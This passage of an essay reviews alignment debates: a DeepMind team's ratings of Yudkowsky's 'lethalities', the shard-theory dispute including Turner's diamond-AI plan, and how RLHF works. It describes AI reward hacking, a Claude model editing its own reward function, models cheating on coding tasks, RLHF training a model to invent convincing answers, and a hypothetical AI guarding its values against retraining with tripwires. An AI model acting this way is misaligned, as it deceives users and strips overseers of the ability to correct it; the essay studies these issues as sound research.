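Lethality 6, the need for a pivotal act, drew the strongest objections. The team agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people must do it with a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action". One respondent thought a tiny group would want to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AI, while the vast majority of the world would prefer many limited systems. In that case, an AI could help most by explaining the risks or improving regulation. A reader asked whether the team thought pivotal acts were unnecessary or just a bad thing to plan for. Krakovna said the team mainly thought they were unnecessary, but also disliked the framing.

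The other two are about the field. Yudkowsky says in lethality 39 that he doesn't know how to train people to notice lethal difficulties without him arguing them into it. One respondent thought it "seems wild to imagine that progress can only happen" if somebody came up with all the arguments themselves, since every existing research field contradicts this. In lethality 42, Yudkowsky claims that a world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now. A respondent answered that either there is a plan or "many surviving worlds don't have a plan", depending on what counts as one.

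The team split on sixteen more lethalities, including much of the technical core of the list. Lethality 17, for example, is the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI particular inner properties or check that it has them. Two people mostly disagreed because interpretability could provide a way, while another agreed because the tools weren't good enough yet. These answers are compatible, since the first is about what interpretability could do in the future and the second is about what it could do at the time.

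Some team members may also have held their ratings quite loosely. The team's ratings of Lethality 33, the claim that an AI's thinking will be utterly alien, ranged from agreement to disagreement. In the comments under the post, one member could no longer remember how they had rated it and now leaned towards "Unclear".

Members of the team had clearly read Christiano's reply. Two respondents mostly agreed with lethality 3, about the first critical try, but called it misleading and pointed to Christiano's disagreement 1. Another cited his disagreement 24 when rating the claim that several AIs would act as one. These citations show that they found his wording useful, but they may already have held the same opinions.

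### Three ratings for one objection

Lethality 13 is the claim that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence won't naturally appear while AI is still too weak to be dangerous. Three people commented on it, and each gave it a different rating.

One team member mostly agreed, expecting many problems to appear early and many others only later. Another was unsure, accepting that some problems would *naturally* arise first in more intelligent systems but thinking that researchers could look for examples in weaker ones. The third mostly disagreed because "we'll get demos of problems". This person thought Yudkowsky expected such demonstrations to be hard to produce or unlikely to help, but noted that he didn't say so outright.

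The last two raters don't seem to disagree about much. Both think researchers can deliberately produce these problems before AI is dangerous, but one took the word "naturally" literally and the other rated what Yudkowsky seemed to be implying.

The respondent who was unsure gave two examples of what to look for. One was reward tampering, where an AI interferes with the signal that scores it. The other was goal misgeneralisation, where an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple video game, by training an AI on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

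The experiment shows how training can leave a goal ambiguous, and it suggests varying the coin's position as a remedy. But the AI in CoinRun wasn't hiding anything from its trainers, so they could see the mistake as soon as they moved the coin. Someone worried about a superintelligence that pretends to want the coin could accept the result and still agree with lethality 13. Yudkowsky and the team disagree about how much researchers can learn about the real problem from an artificial early example, a question nobody was asked to rate.

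The ratings for lethality 14, which says that some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous conditions, show the difficulty more clearly. Two people mostly agreed with it but raised the same objection as before. One called it "misleadingly true" because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try, and the other said researchers could usefully study the problems in safe conditions. The same objection therefore accompanied "Mostly agree" on lethality 14 and "Mostly disagree" on lethality 13. The authors listed lethality 14 among the points of most agreement and lethality 13 among the most controversial, although the comments suggest that the team thought much the same about both.

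People could also give the same rating for unrelated reasons. Lethality 30 is the claim that no output a person can check is powerful enough to save the world. One respondent disagreed because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Another disagreed because they rejected the pivotal-act framing, a reason unrelated to how well people can check an AI's work.

The authors saw part of this problem. They wrote that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how severe its implications for risk were, and that many of these answers ended up in the middle of the scale. They thought it would have been better to collect two scores, one for the statement and one for what it implied about risk. I think the problem goes a little further, because on lethality 30 a second score still wouldn't separate the two reasons.

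### The cruxes and what became of them

The authors drew seven cruxes from the arguments that split the team most. Krakovna revisited four of them in a self-review for LessWrong's annual review of 2022 posts, and her answers describe the models and politics of 2023.

| Crux | Krakovna's later comment |
|---|---|
| How powerful must an AI or a plan be to save the world? | None |
| Is global cooperation so hard that AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work? | Somewhat more optimistic about cooperation, after a year of progress on governance |
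| Will developers know how capable their models are? | Some progress on concrete tests, but not clear how well they measure the right things |
| Will capabilities increase smoothly? | None |
| Will AI become useful for alignment or cooperation before it is good at advanced deception? | Deception seemed to lag a bit behind usefulness, but this could change |
| Is it hard to avoid an AI that pursues results at any cost? | Language models seemed surprisingly free of this for their level of ability |
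| How much extra does an aligned AGI cost compared with an unaligned one? | None |

All four comments lean towards the team's side of the argument with Yudkowsky, but none settles a crux, because he expects the trouble to come from much stronger systems.

### Five implications for the team's work

The authors of the survey ended their summary with five "possible implications for our work":

- work on cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI, for example through rules on computing power, publication norms and demonstrations of misalignment;
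- look for ways to limit an AI's unaligned pursuit of results, such as process-based feedback, which rewards sensible steps instead of good outcomes;
- get better at monitoring and controlling what AI can do;
- test whether more capable systems really do learn to evade interpretability tools when developers train against those tools;
- continue and expand work on interpretability and process-based feedback.

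In her self-review, Krakovna wrote that the team was working on "basically all of these things". She expected the ratings to still hold, perhaps with a slight shift towards disagreement, but she hadn't rerun the survey. She had hoped that other groups would rate the list. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew nobody used it.

Her statement is weak evidence that the survey changed the team's research. She says they were doing the work, but not that the survey prompted it. The last item on the list is explicitly a continuation, so it can't count as a new direction. The others are broad enough that a safety team at a large AI company would probably have taken up most of them without reading Yudkowsky. Still, the team had discussed his list partly to see what it meant for their work, and the discussion may have raised the priority of some projects without anyone recording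 it.

### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The team's basic picture seems to have changed little in the three years after the 2022 survey. In April 2025, DeepMind published a long plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Axios reported as a warning that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). Filan (2025) discussed its assumptions with a DeepMind researcher in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, and two of them closely match the survey. The first is that there is no human ceiling on AI's abilities, which is lethality 1. The second is that progress will be approximately continuous. One respondent in 2022 had likewise accepted lethality 1 but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous.

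*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives a fuller account of the team's work, and several of the projects fit the implications from 2022. One is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI can be rewarded for a step that sets up a successful cheat later. MONA trains the AI only on the reward for the present step, so it gets no reward for preparing a later cheat. The overseer also rewards steps that look likely to help later, so the AI can still learn long plans if the overseer can see the point of them. This is close to the survey's idea of limiting the unaligned pursuit of results.

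The team has also studied when developers can train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, without making that reasoning unreadable. Lethality 27 is the same worry about training against interpretability tools. For capability monitoring, the team has built tests of whether a model can act stealthily and whether it understands its own situation.

The match is poorer for cooperation. Shah and Farquhar describe helping to build a tentative industry consensus on preserving readable chains of thought, and Google's internal framework for severe risks, but they mention no work on rules for computing power. Some of this is outside an alignment team's control. Krakovna told a reader of the survey that the team couldn't shut down projects at DeepMind, only make recommendations.

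Shah and Farquhar don't mention the survey or Yudkowsky's list, and they give other reasons for changing their priorities. They began experiments on monitoring because it seemed plausible that developers would soon need it. They moved most of their interpretability work away from one method after mainly negative results. More capable models and experimental findings explain these decisions well enough without the forum debate.

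The team's newest area, Deep Alignment, has no counterpart among the five implications. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models, Google's main AI systems, because these seemed a poor analogy for future risks. They now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress to have "a good chance of directly transferring". Yudkowsky's warnings about the leap to dangerous AI conflict with this view. Shah still didn't accept those warnings in December 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he expected to see problems coming. He acknowledged some risk at the point where AI becomes able to take over, but thought researchers could already work on the underlying challenges.

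A smaller piece of work is better evidence of influence. In a comment thanking someone who had found the survey useful, Krakovna added "understanding / distilling threat models" to a list of the team's research, giving as one example an analysis of the "sharp left turn", Soares's scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further than its alignment. The team is very unlikely to have written that analysis if MIRI hadn't proposed the scenario. But a separate post by Soares prompted the analysis, and one of the survey's respondents had already said that a sharp left turn didn't seem that likely.

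## The dispute over shard theory

The public argument over shard theory started from lethality 19 on Yudkowsky's list, where he claims that nobody knows how to use rewards, or the error scores that training is meant to reduce, to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than only about its own sensory data. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, answered in June 2022 that humans show it can be done. He and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, built a research agenda on that answer.

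### Predictable values and chosen values

Turner answered in a comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He pointed out that people care about their families and about animals, and keep caring when their picture of the world changes. A child who learns that animals are made of cells still gets excited about them. The genome sets this up millions of times a day, apparently with fairly crude reward signals, so Turner argued that some way of tying values to real things must exist. He thought he had a good idea of what it was and had written it up, but he hadn't published it because the document had made sense to perhaps ten people and he didn't want to put readers off with a poor version.

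A commenter replied that this dealt with only part of lethality 19. An AI developer wants the AI to care about something in particular, but nobody chooses what a human will care about. If evolution counts as having chosen, it failed, because people don't devote themselves to spreading their genes.

Turner answered that human values aren't arbitrary, because parents can be fairly sure that their child will care about people and tasty food, and won't care much about door hinges. He also thought evolution failed to make humans care about genetic fitness because reward strengthens the thinking that led up to it, and our ancestors had no thoughts about genetic fitness for reward to strengthen.

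The two then worked out what they disagreed about, which is uncommon in these threads. The commenter accepted that humans show a reliable mapping between how a mind develops and what it ends up caring about. But humans don't show that anyone can choose those things in advance and get them, which alignment probably needs. Turner asked whether the mapping therefore had to be "flexibly steerable", so that a developer could make a mind care about dogs, rocks or cooperation with humans, and the commenter said yes.

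A parent can predict that a child will like sweets but couldn't raise a child to love door hinges above everything else. AI developers have much more control over a learner's experiences and rewards than parents do. Shard theorists hope this control is enough to instill the values developers choose, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is.

### How a shard forms

Turner and Pope published their main statement of the theory in September 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and that past reinforcement has shaped. Their running example is a baby with a juice pouch:

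1. The baby starts with reward circuitry fixed by its genome. The rest of its brain starts out more or less random, according to *Shard Theory*, an overview of the position.
2. Juice touches the baby's tongue and triggers reward. The brain strengthens whatever led to this, such as a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in view.
3. Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, and so builds up a model of the room. One day it happens to turn round, sees juice and drinks it. Reward now strengthens turning round when the baby believes there is juice behind it.
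4. After many such events, the influence depends on where the baby thinks the juice is, even when it can't see any. The baby has a juice shard.
5. Other shards grow in the same way. When the baby learns to plan, each active shard "bids" for plans that lead to the thing it concerns. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back again gets neither, so training favours some way of settling the bids.

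Adult values grow by the same process. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward and so strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke. The value attaches to the friend because the person was thinking about the friend when the reward arrived. This is Turner's solution to lethality 19.

Shard theory is a theory of human beings, but the name also covers a set of claims about AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk, introduced it in an interview with Pope as a view based on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Turner once tried to explain the two uses of the name to a confused reader, then admitted that his explanation was still somewhat ambiguous. Observations of toddlers can support the human theory, but they support the AI theory only if training a neural network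 resembles learning in a brain in the relevant respects. Turner acknowledged that an AI won't have the same learning biases as a person and that experiments would be needed to tell whether the theory fits.

### Why reward might not be what an AI wants

The best-known claim to come out of this work, argued in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that a trained AI probably won't have reward as its main aim. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Textbooks describe such a program as trying to maximise its reward.

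He defined a "reward optimizer" as something that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would rather have the reward signal from pizza than the pizza itself.

The simplest training rule shows why he doubted that training produces such a thing. In the method called REINFORCE, after each action the trainer changes the network like this:

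θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and R scales the step in that direction. Reward is therefore a multiplier in the trainer's calculation, and the network may have no representation of it.

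In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the AI's habits of noticing, grabbing and binning rubbish. Later the AI works out that it could press the button itself. It doesn't, because it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button and can foresee that pressing it would make it care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

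A common objection is that training selects whatever gets the most reward, so it must select for wanting reward. Turner replied that the same argument would support other conclusions equally well. If the AI gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching goals. Evolution, similarly, selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it.

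Turner was less successful in saying how widely the claim applies. Some algorithms keep a table of each situation's value and work backwards from distant rewards, and mathematicians have proved that these converge on the best possible policy. Turner answered that the proofs require the program to try everything, which would destroy any real robot. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed this at length, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a reader's attempt to find out who was right. Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, especially those that plan ahead, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero. In Gwern's view, Turner had described a narrow and largely obsolete class.

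Turner narrowed his essay in two notes, without crediting a critic in either. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because this isn't true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about methods like REINFORCE, which don't plan with a learned model of the world.

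### A plan for an AI that makes diamonds

In autumn 2022 Turner set out how somebody might use shard theory to choose an AI's values, in response to a complaint that he criticised the usual way of dividing up the alignment problem without offering a specific alternative. The task was to train an AI that cares about diamonds and makes a lot of them. Choosing diamonds avoids the question of what humans value, so the AI could kill everybody and still succeed at the task. Turner wasn't trying to build a diamond *maximiser*, which he thought extremely hard and unnatural. He also said that he was making up the details and that AGI was more likely to come from language models than from a robot like the one in his example.

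The plan goes as follows:

1. **Learning the concept.** Train a network to predict a large amount of text, images and video, then to imitate people doing tasks in a simulation. Include plenty of diamonds. By the end, the network has a concept of a diamond much like ours.
2. **Forming the shard.** Put the AI in a robot and reward it for approaching a diamond. Swap the diamond for other objects and penalise it for approaching those. Whether a diamond is present is the simplest thing that separates the good cases from the bad ones, so training ties the approach to the diamond concept. The AI doesn't know about the training process yet and so can't game it.
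3. **Growing more capable.** Set harder and harder tasks, from simulated chess to real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. A maze-solving shard gets stronger only in mazes, whereas the diamond shard gets stronger everywhere. The trainers also offer gambles. A certain two diamonds comes with a penalty and a 50% chance of five comes with a reward, which pushes the AI towards the larger expected number.
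4. **Protecting its values.** The AI comes to understand how training changes it. Because it mostly wants diamonds, and losing that desire would mean fewer diamonds, it guards against the change, for instance with tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself.
5. **Settling its values.** By now it also has weaker shards for power, reward, games and human approval. These bargain with the diamond shard and merge into a single stable set of preferences, in which diamonds have most of the weight.

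Turner listed the questions he couldn't answer, including whether the diamond shard would keep its influence against the other shards once the AI could think about itself, and whether a sudden jump in self-understanding would disrupt the AI's values. For example, if an AI valued being near diamonds because it believed it was a robot, it isn't clear what it would value after learning it was a program running on a server farm.

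### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Nate Soares of MIRI replied briefly because he thought a quick sketch of his views was better than silence. His objections applied to different stages of the plan.

He argued that stage 3 wouldn't produce a general intelligence. In his view, a robot trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, while training it on problems that demand thought would also build up goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that chess and mazes do demand thought. He expected the network to have picked up useful skills from imitating people, and reward to find better ways of combining them, much as a simple statistical formula can beat the experts who told its designer which facts to look at. Turner agreed that other goals would form as well, so he relied on stages 4 and 5 to keep them subordinate.

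The objection to stage 2 was that the AI would learn to like glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds, rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner asked why the AI would like these things "rather than" the existence of diamonds and not "in addition to" it. He still called this one of the main ways his plan could fail, though he thought fairly simple changes to the training might fix it.

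Soares's most serious objection concerns reflection, in stages 4 and 5. When people reflect on a conflict between their values, the strongest doesn't always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, have a faint sense that this is wrong, and decide on reflection that the faint sense was right. Soares saw nothing in Turner's account of reflection to prevent a strong diamond shard from losing in the same way. Turner replied that Soares had read the wrong part. His argument, in the next two sections, was that an AI deciding mainly by how many diamonds will result won't choose to become one that makes none. He said the enjoyment of mockery loses because other strong values directly oppose it, and the AI need not have any value that opposes diamonds so directly.

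The answer works only if the diamond shard is in charge when the AI reflects. A commenter argued that the shards closest to the planning machinery, those for gaining power or finding things out, may do the reflecting instead. They could treat the love of diamonds as an odd habit to plan around, as people often treat a craving for ice cream. Turner's plan is to reward the AI for reaching diamonds in mazes, and it is hard to say how much influence that would give the diamond shard over a decision about which values to keep. Another commenter suggested putting the AI in situations where it has to reflect and rewarding it for deciding in favour of diamonds. This might help, but a clever AI might also learn to give the answer the trainers want.

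Soares also objected to the exercise itself. MIRI had posed the diamond problem to find out how to aim a mind at a target in general, and an AI that happens to make some diamonds wouldn't show anyone how to do that. Turner replied that MIRI had picked the wrong problem. He said "use deep learning" had turned out to be good advice for getting a computer to recognise pictures, though it didn't explain how the finished network would do it. Soares wanted an understanding that would hold at any level of intelligence, while Turner would settle for a recipe with good reasons to expect it to work.

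### Imperfect labels

John Wentworth thought most of Turner's plan was right but saw a fatal flaw in stage 2. People make mistakes when they hand out rewards. If the AI can form a concept of "whatever gets rewarded", that concept will fit the training better than "diamond" does, because it also fits the mistakes. Training will then strengthen it at the expense of the diamond concept. He recalled an experiment in which a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because this looked to the human judges like grasping.

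A supporter of the plan replied that it is difficult for networks to infer a remote cause like the labelling process, and that even neuroscientists don't generally end up living for the activity of their own reward circuits. Wentworth then modified the argument, saying that the AI needn't understand the whole process because people's errors have simple patterns that it could learn early on. The supporter then expected a mixture of shards based on slightly different concepts of a diamond, perhaps with too much weight on nicely cut ones. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because situations that make one imperfect proxy fail often make the others fail too.

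I think Wentworth had the stronger argument here. It doesn't depend on the AI wanting reward, so *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't answer it. Turner later said this was why he hadn't cited the essay in his reply.

In the same thread, a reader strongly upvoted the plan for being so concrete but said they found it deeply confused, and were commenting because posts have no disagreement vote. Turner asked for links to any known fatal objection. If there weren't any, he said, the field had been too quick to adopt its standard picture of alignment.

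### From shards to an agent

Another commenter saw a gap between stages 3 and 4, where simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, turn into shards that have beliefs, make plans and negotiate. Researchers had always known that AI would start as a set of crude rules and end as a rational agent, but not what came in between. The commenter thought shard theory left the same question open about the shards themselves. Richard Ngo likewise objected that shard theorists neglect how coherent agents emerge from shards.

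Turner answered the commenter by quoting the story of the baby and the juice, which does describe the beginnings of planning. He said that the gap was smaller than the commenter claimed but still substantial, and that he was working on pseudocode for how an AI made of shards might plan and reflect. Soares's argument about reflection depends on this part of the theory, and without it neither he nor Turner could show how the bargaining in stage 5 would turn out.

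Charlie Steiner objected that the plan leaves important quantities unspecified. Someone has to get the right shard to form after the AI has a good enough concept of what it is supposed to value, but before it locks in its values. Steiner was sure that some timing would work in principle but doubted that anyone could find it soon enough. He had the same worry about which values to aim for. He suggested starting with Atari games and simulated robots, where researchers could vary the order of training and try to predict what the AI would learn to pursue. He thought this would be good research even if shard theory failed as an approach to alignment.

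Much of the argument that followed was about Steiner's title, in which he called the missing pieces "magic". One reader downvoted the post over the word. Steiner kept it for the time being, saying that spelling out what he meant would take eleven more words. A defender of shard theory made a better objection, that the plan might work as it stood even if people needed more research to become confident that it would. This is logically correct, but it wouldn't much reassure someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous AI. Steiner's title exaggerated, but his point about timing still holds.

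Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, from December 2022, made the position easier to argue about by splitting it into separate claims. The first is that shards are a good way to describe agents. Later theses make much bolder claims, including that an AI's values depend heavily on the order in which it learns things, and that developers can reliably shape its final values by changing the rewards. A reader can accept the first thesis and reject everything about control. The two bolder claims are also in some tension, because the more the final values depend on the exact course of training, the more precisely developers have to manage it.

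### Genes and evolution

An evolutionary psychologist attacked the theory's account of human values in an essay on the EA Forum. Researchers studying twins and other relatives have found that genes account for some of the differences between people's values, including religious values. This seemed hard to reconcile with Turner's view that the genome can't encode values in the brain directly and has to rely on simple rewards and learning.

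Turner replied that genes could affect values indirectly. They build the reward circuitry and set how the brain learns, so two people with different genes can have the same experiences and come to value different things. The reply is sound, within limits, because a twin study measures how much genes matter, not how they act. For the same reason, heritability can't count in favour of the theory. Little of this affects the diamond plan, since a developer chooses an AI's rewards directly.

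*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which Pope posted in March 2023, responded to claims Yudkowsky had made in a podcast interview. Pope argued that Yudkowsky was wrong to compare AI training with evolution. Evolution selected genomes, and each genome set up a learner that acquired its values during its own lifetime. Pope thought AI training was much more like that lifetime learning, because it changes the network's own connections. He therefore thought that evidence about how human learning produces human values outweighed anything one could infer from evolution.

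Yudkowsky responded that the post was long and asked which part Pope considered strongest. He also wondered why Pope had answered a simplified interview instead of Yudkowsky's written arguments. Pope's comparison weakens the argument from evolution, as Christiano's comparison with animal breeding had. But it brings back the objection from June 2022 that human learning has predictable results which nobody chose.

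### What the proponents worked on next

Turner had said that interpretability experiments should decide whether the theory applied to AI, and his next large project was such an experiment. The group that moved the coin in CoinRun had also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, one of these networks sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

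In 2023 Turner and several collaborators looked inside this network, which has about 3.5 million adjustable numbers. They found eleven channels, each a grid of values laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. They then tried two ways of changing its behaviour without retraining it:

- They ran the same maze with and without cheese, took the difference between the network's internal values, and subtracted it while the network was running. The network then acted largely as if it couldn't see the cheese.
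- They raised a value at a chosen spot in one of the cheese channels. This drew the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, though not reliably everywhere.

The team concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the situation determined which one guided its behaviour. Shard theory predicts this, but the result is only modest support for the theory, because the researchers who trained the network had deliberately made its goal ambiguous, and someone unfamiliar with shard theory might also have expected a mixture. The network also can't reflect on itself, so the experiment has no bearing on Soares's argument about reflection.

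The subtraction trick grew into a line of research called activation steering. Turner and others applied it to GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small. They took the model's internal values for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the difference to its internal values as it wrote, which made its text more loving. In 2024 Turner helped develop gradient routing, in which developers choose which parts of a network learn from which data by blocking the training updates to the other parts. They can later remove a part along with what it learned. Researchers can use either method without believing in shards, but both are attempts at the kind of steering that the commenter had found missing in the human example.

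Pope continued the argument with Yudkowsky's camp more directly. In late 2023 he and Nora Belrose argued in an essay that AI will be easy to control, partly because developers can read and change everything in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

### What Turner still holds

By 2025 leading language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. Many people took this as proof that AI systems optimize for reward after all. Turner, looking back at his essay, wrote that he had nearly agreed and had drafted a partial retraction. He then decided that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. One is finding an unintended way to do the task, as a model does when it writes in the expected answers. The other is optimizing the reward number itself, for instance by trying to overwrite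 the program that calculates it.

Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with easily discovered tricks, such as echoing a user's political views, and moving on to more sophisticated and serious ones. The researchers then gave Claude the chance to edit its own reward function, which it did in a tiny fraction of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts the result in his favour, but Anthropic's researchers were more struck that it happened at all, since they hadn't trained the model to do it.

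Even so, Turner considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that an AI would form other goals before it learned about reward. He no longer endorses that argument, because a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and act accordingly. He had been picturing a robot and a button, and says he made the mistake because he did not yet understand language models deeply.

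He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, and he has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal. This is much more specific than most of what either side said in 2022. The standard is also demanding, and models could do a lot of damage by cheating at their tasks without meeting it.

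### Critics, results or jobs

Critics influenced what Turner wrote. One prompted the diamond plan by asking for an alternative. Turner has said he wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* partly in response to Yudkowsky's list, which he thought assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers. In several posts from late 2022, he tried to answer a question from the diamond thread about whether an AI that thinks hard enough will end up fooling its own values.

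It is much harder to find an experiment that Turner began or dropped because of the dispute. The maze project fits Steiner's advice to study small environments, but it fits Turner's own earlier call for interpretability work just as well. Activation steering grew out of the maze results. Turner had moved to Google DeepMind by early 2025, when he and colleagues reported that they had stopped a later steering project because steering, which had made an earlier Gemini model more truthful, did no better than good prompting on a newer one. His new job gave him access to those models and may have moved him towards methods useful in current systems. He credits his change of mind about reward to learning how language models work, not to Gwern.

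The annual reviews contain more about onlookers. One reviewer wrote that shard theory showed both the upsides and the "pathologies of the local epistemic community". The reviewer thought most of its claims were true, but that neuroscientists and people who model the mind as many agents had already made almost all of the true ones. A commenter on the original post had similarly remarked how closely the bidding shards resembled an account of how lampreys make decisions. To the reviewer, the new claims, such as the one about the genome, seemed confused, and the new vocabulary cut readers off from existing research. But the reviewer also thought the theory's popularity had led some people at AI companies to work on the mathematical structure of human values. If so, this is the dispute's largest effect on research, though the reviewer doesn't name them.

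Another reviewer finally understood a central problem in alignment by reading *Reward is not the optimization target*, and ranked it among the best posts of 2022. They later retracted the review because, they explained, they felt unsure about the technical details and were conforming to people who disagreed with Turner. They then restored it, clarifying that models might well seek reward.

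## The dispute over RLHF as an approach to alignment

Unlike shard theory, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already in commercial use when the argument over it grew heated. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. Within two months, alignment researchers were arguing over whether the method makes AI safer, and whether people worried about AI should have developed it. Paul Christiano, who had led some of the early work at OpenAI, was defending his past decisions.

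### How RLHF works

RLHF turns people's preferences between answers into a reward, since most people can say which of two answers they prefer but hardly anyone can write a formula for a good one. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the robot they trained on it did a much less elegant flip.

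For a chatbot, developers begin with a model that has learned to predict a large amount of text. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the rest of the process into three steps:

1. People look at pairs of answers from the starting model and pick the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
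3. Developers use reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

In step 2, the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Training reduces the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. The loss is large when the model gave the other choice a high probability.

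In step 3, developers look for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers y, and it grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones. β sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

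Suppose a user asks when an obscure bridge opened, and the model hasn't learned the date. The starting model outputs "I don't know" 80% of the time and a convincing made-up date 20% of the time. A labeller who can't check the date prefers the made-up answer. If the reward model initially scores the honest answer 1 and the made-up one 0, it assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. Training changes the scores to 0 and 2 respectively, which raises the probability to 88% and reduces the loss to 0.13.

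With β = 1, the third step then compares possibilities like these:

| Chance of inventing a date | Average reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the starting model) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

The ideal new model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). For the invented date, that probability is close to 65%, even though every step has worked as designed. A penalty four times as large would lower it to 29%, and one a quarter of the size would raise it to 99.9%.

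### Several questions under one name

In December 2022 people were asking whether RLHF was a promising alignment strategy or only a way to make AI more capable, and they often meant different things. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, pulled the questions apart and gave a quick answer to each. These are the main ones:

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
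|---|---|
| Would feedback from unaided people align a very powerful AI? | Probably not |
| Could RLHF be part of a plan that works? | Yes, very likely |
| Were the first papers on it worth writing? | Yes, to some extent |
| Did the work bring dangerous AI closer? | Quite plausibly, which is probably bad |
| Should people work on improving RLHF itself? | It probably helps alignment a little, but he doesn't normally recommend it |

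He gave the first answer for two reasons. People can't reward good behaviour when they don't know which behaviour is good, and when they misjudge it, as with the bridge, they reward the AI for deceiving them. Even perfect feedback wouldn't reveal an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. He called the plan the baseline for a company that hadn't really tried, and doubted that many alignment researchers were proposing it.

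A more careful plan would give the human judges AI assistance and have a separate team search for situations where the model behaves badly. It would still train the model on somebody's evaluations, so Shlegeris expected good plans to include RLHF. He compared RLHF to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network, which any plan would also use but nobody would call an alignment plan.

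The researcher davidad replied first, and thought that most of these answers were uncontroversial and that the question people really cared about was whether to build alignment schemes on top of RLHF. Shlegeris had said that a large share of the best research would do this but, as davidad pointed out, had given no direct argument for it. Shlegeris replied that some people did dispute the other answers, which may be true.

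He also offered an argument of his own against the method:

1. Human judges make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive invention to "I don't know".
2. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned are more likely to be well reasoned, and a model trained on that text keeps some of this connection.
3. Reinforcement learning breaks the connection, because it pushes the model towards whatever looks good to the judges.
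4. It would be safer to generate many answers from the original model and keep the best, since this leaves the connection in place.

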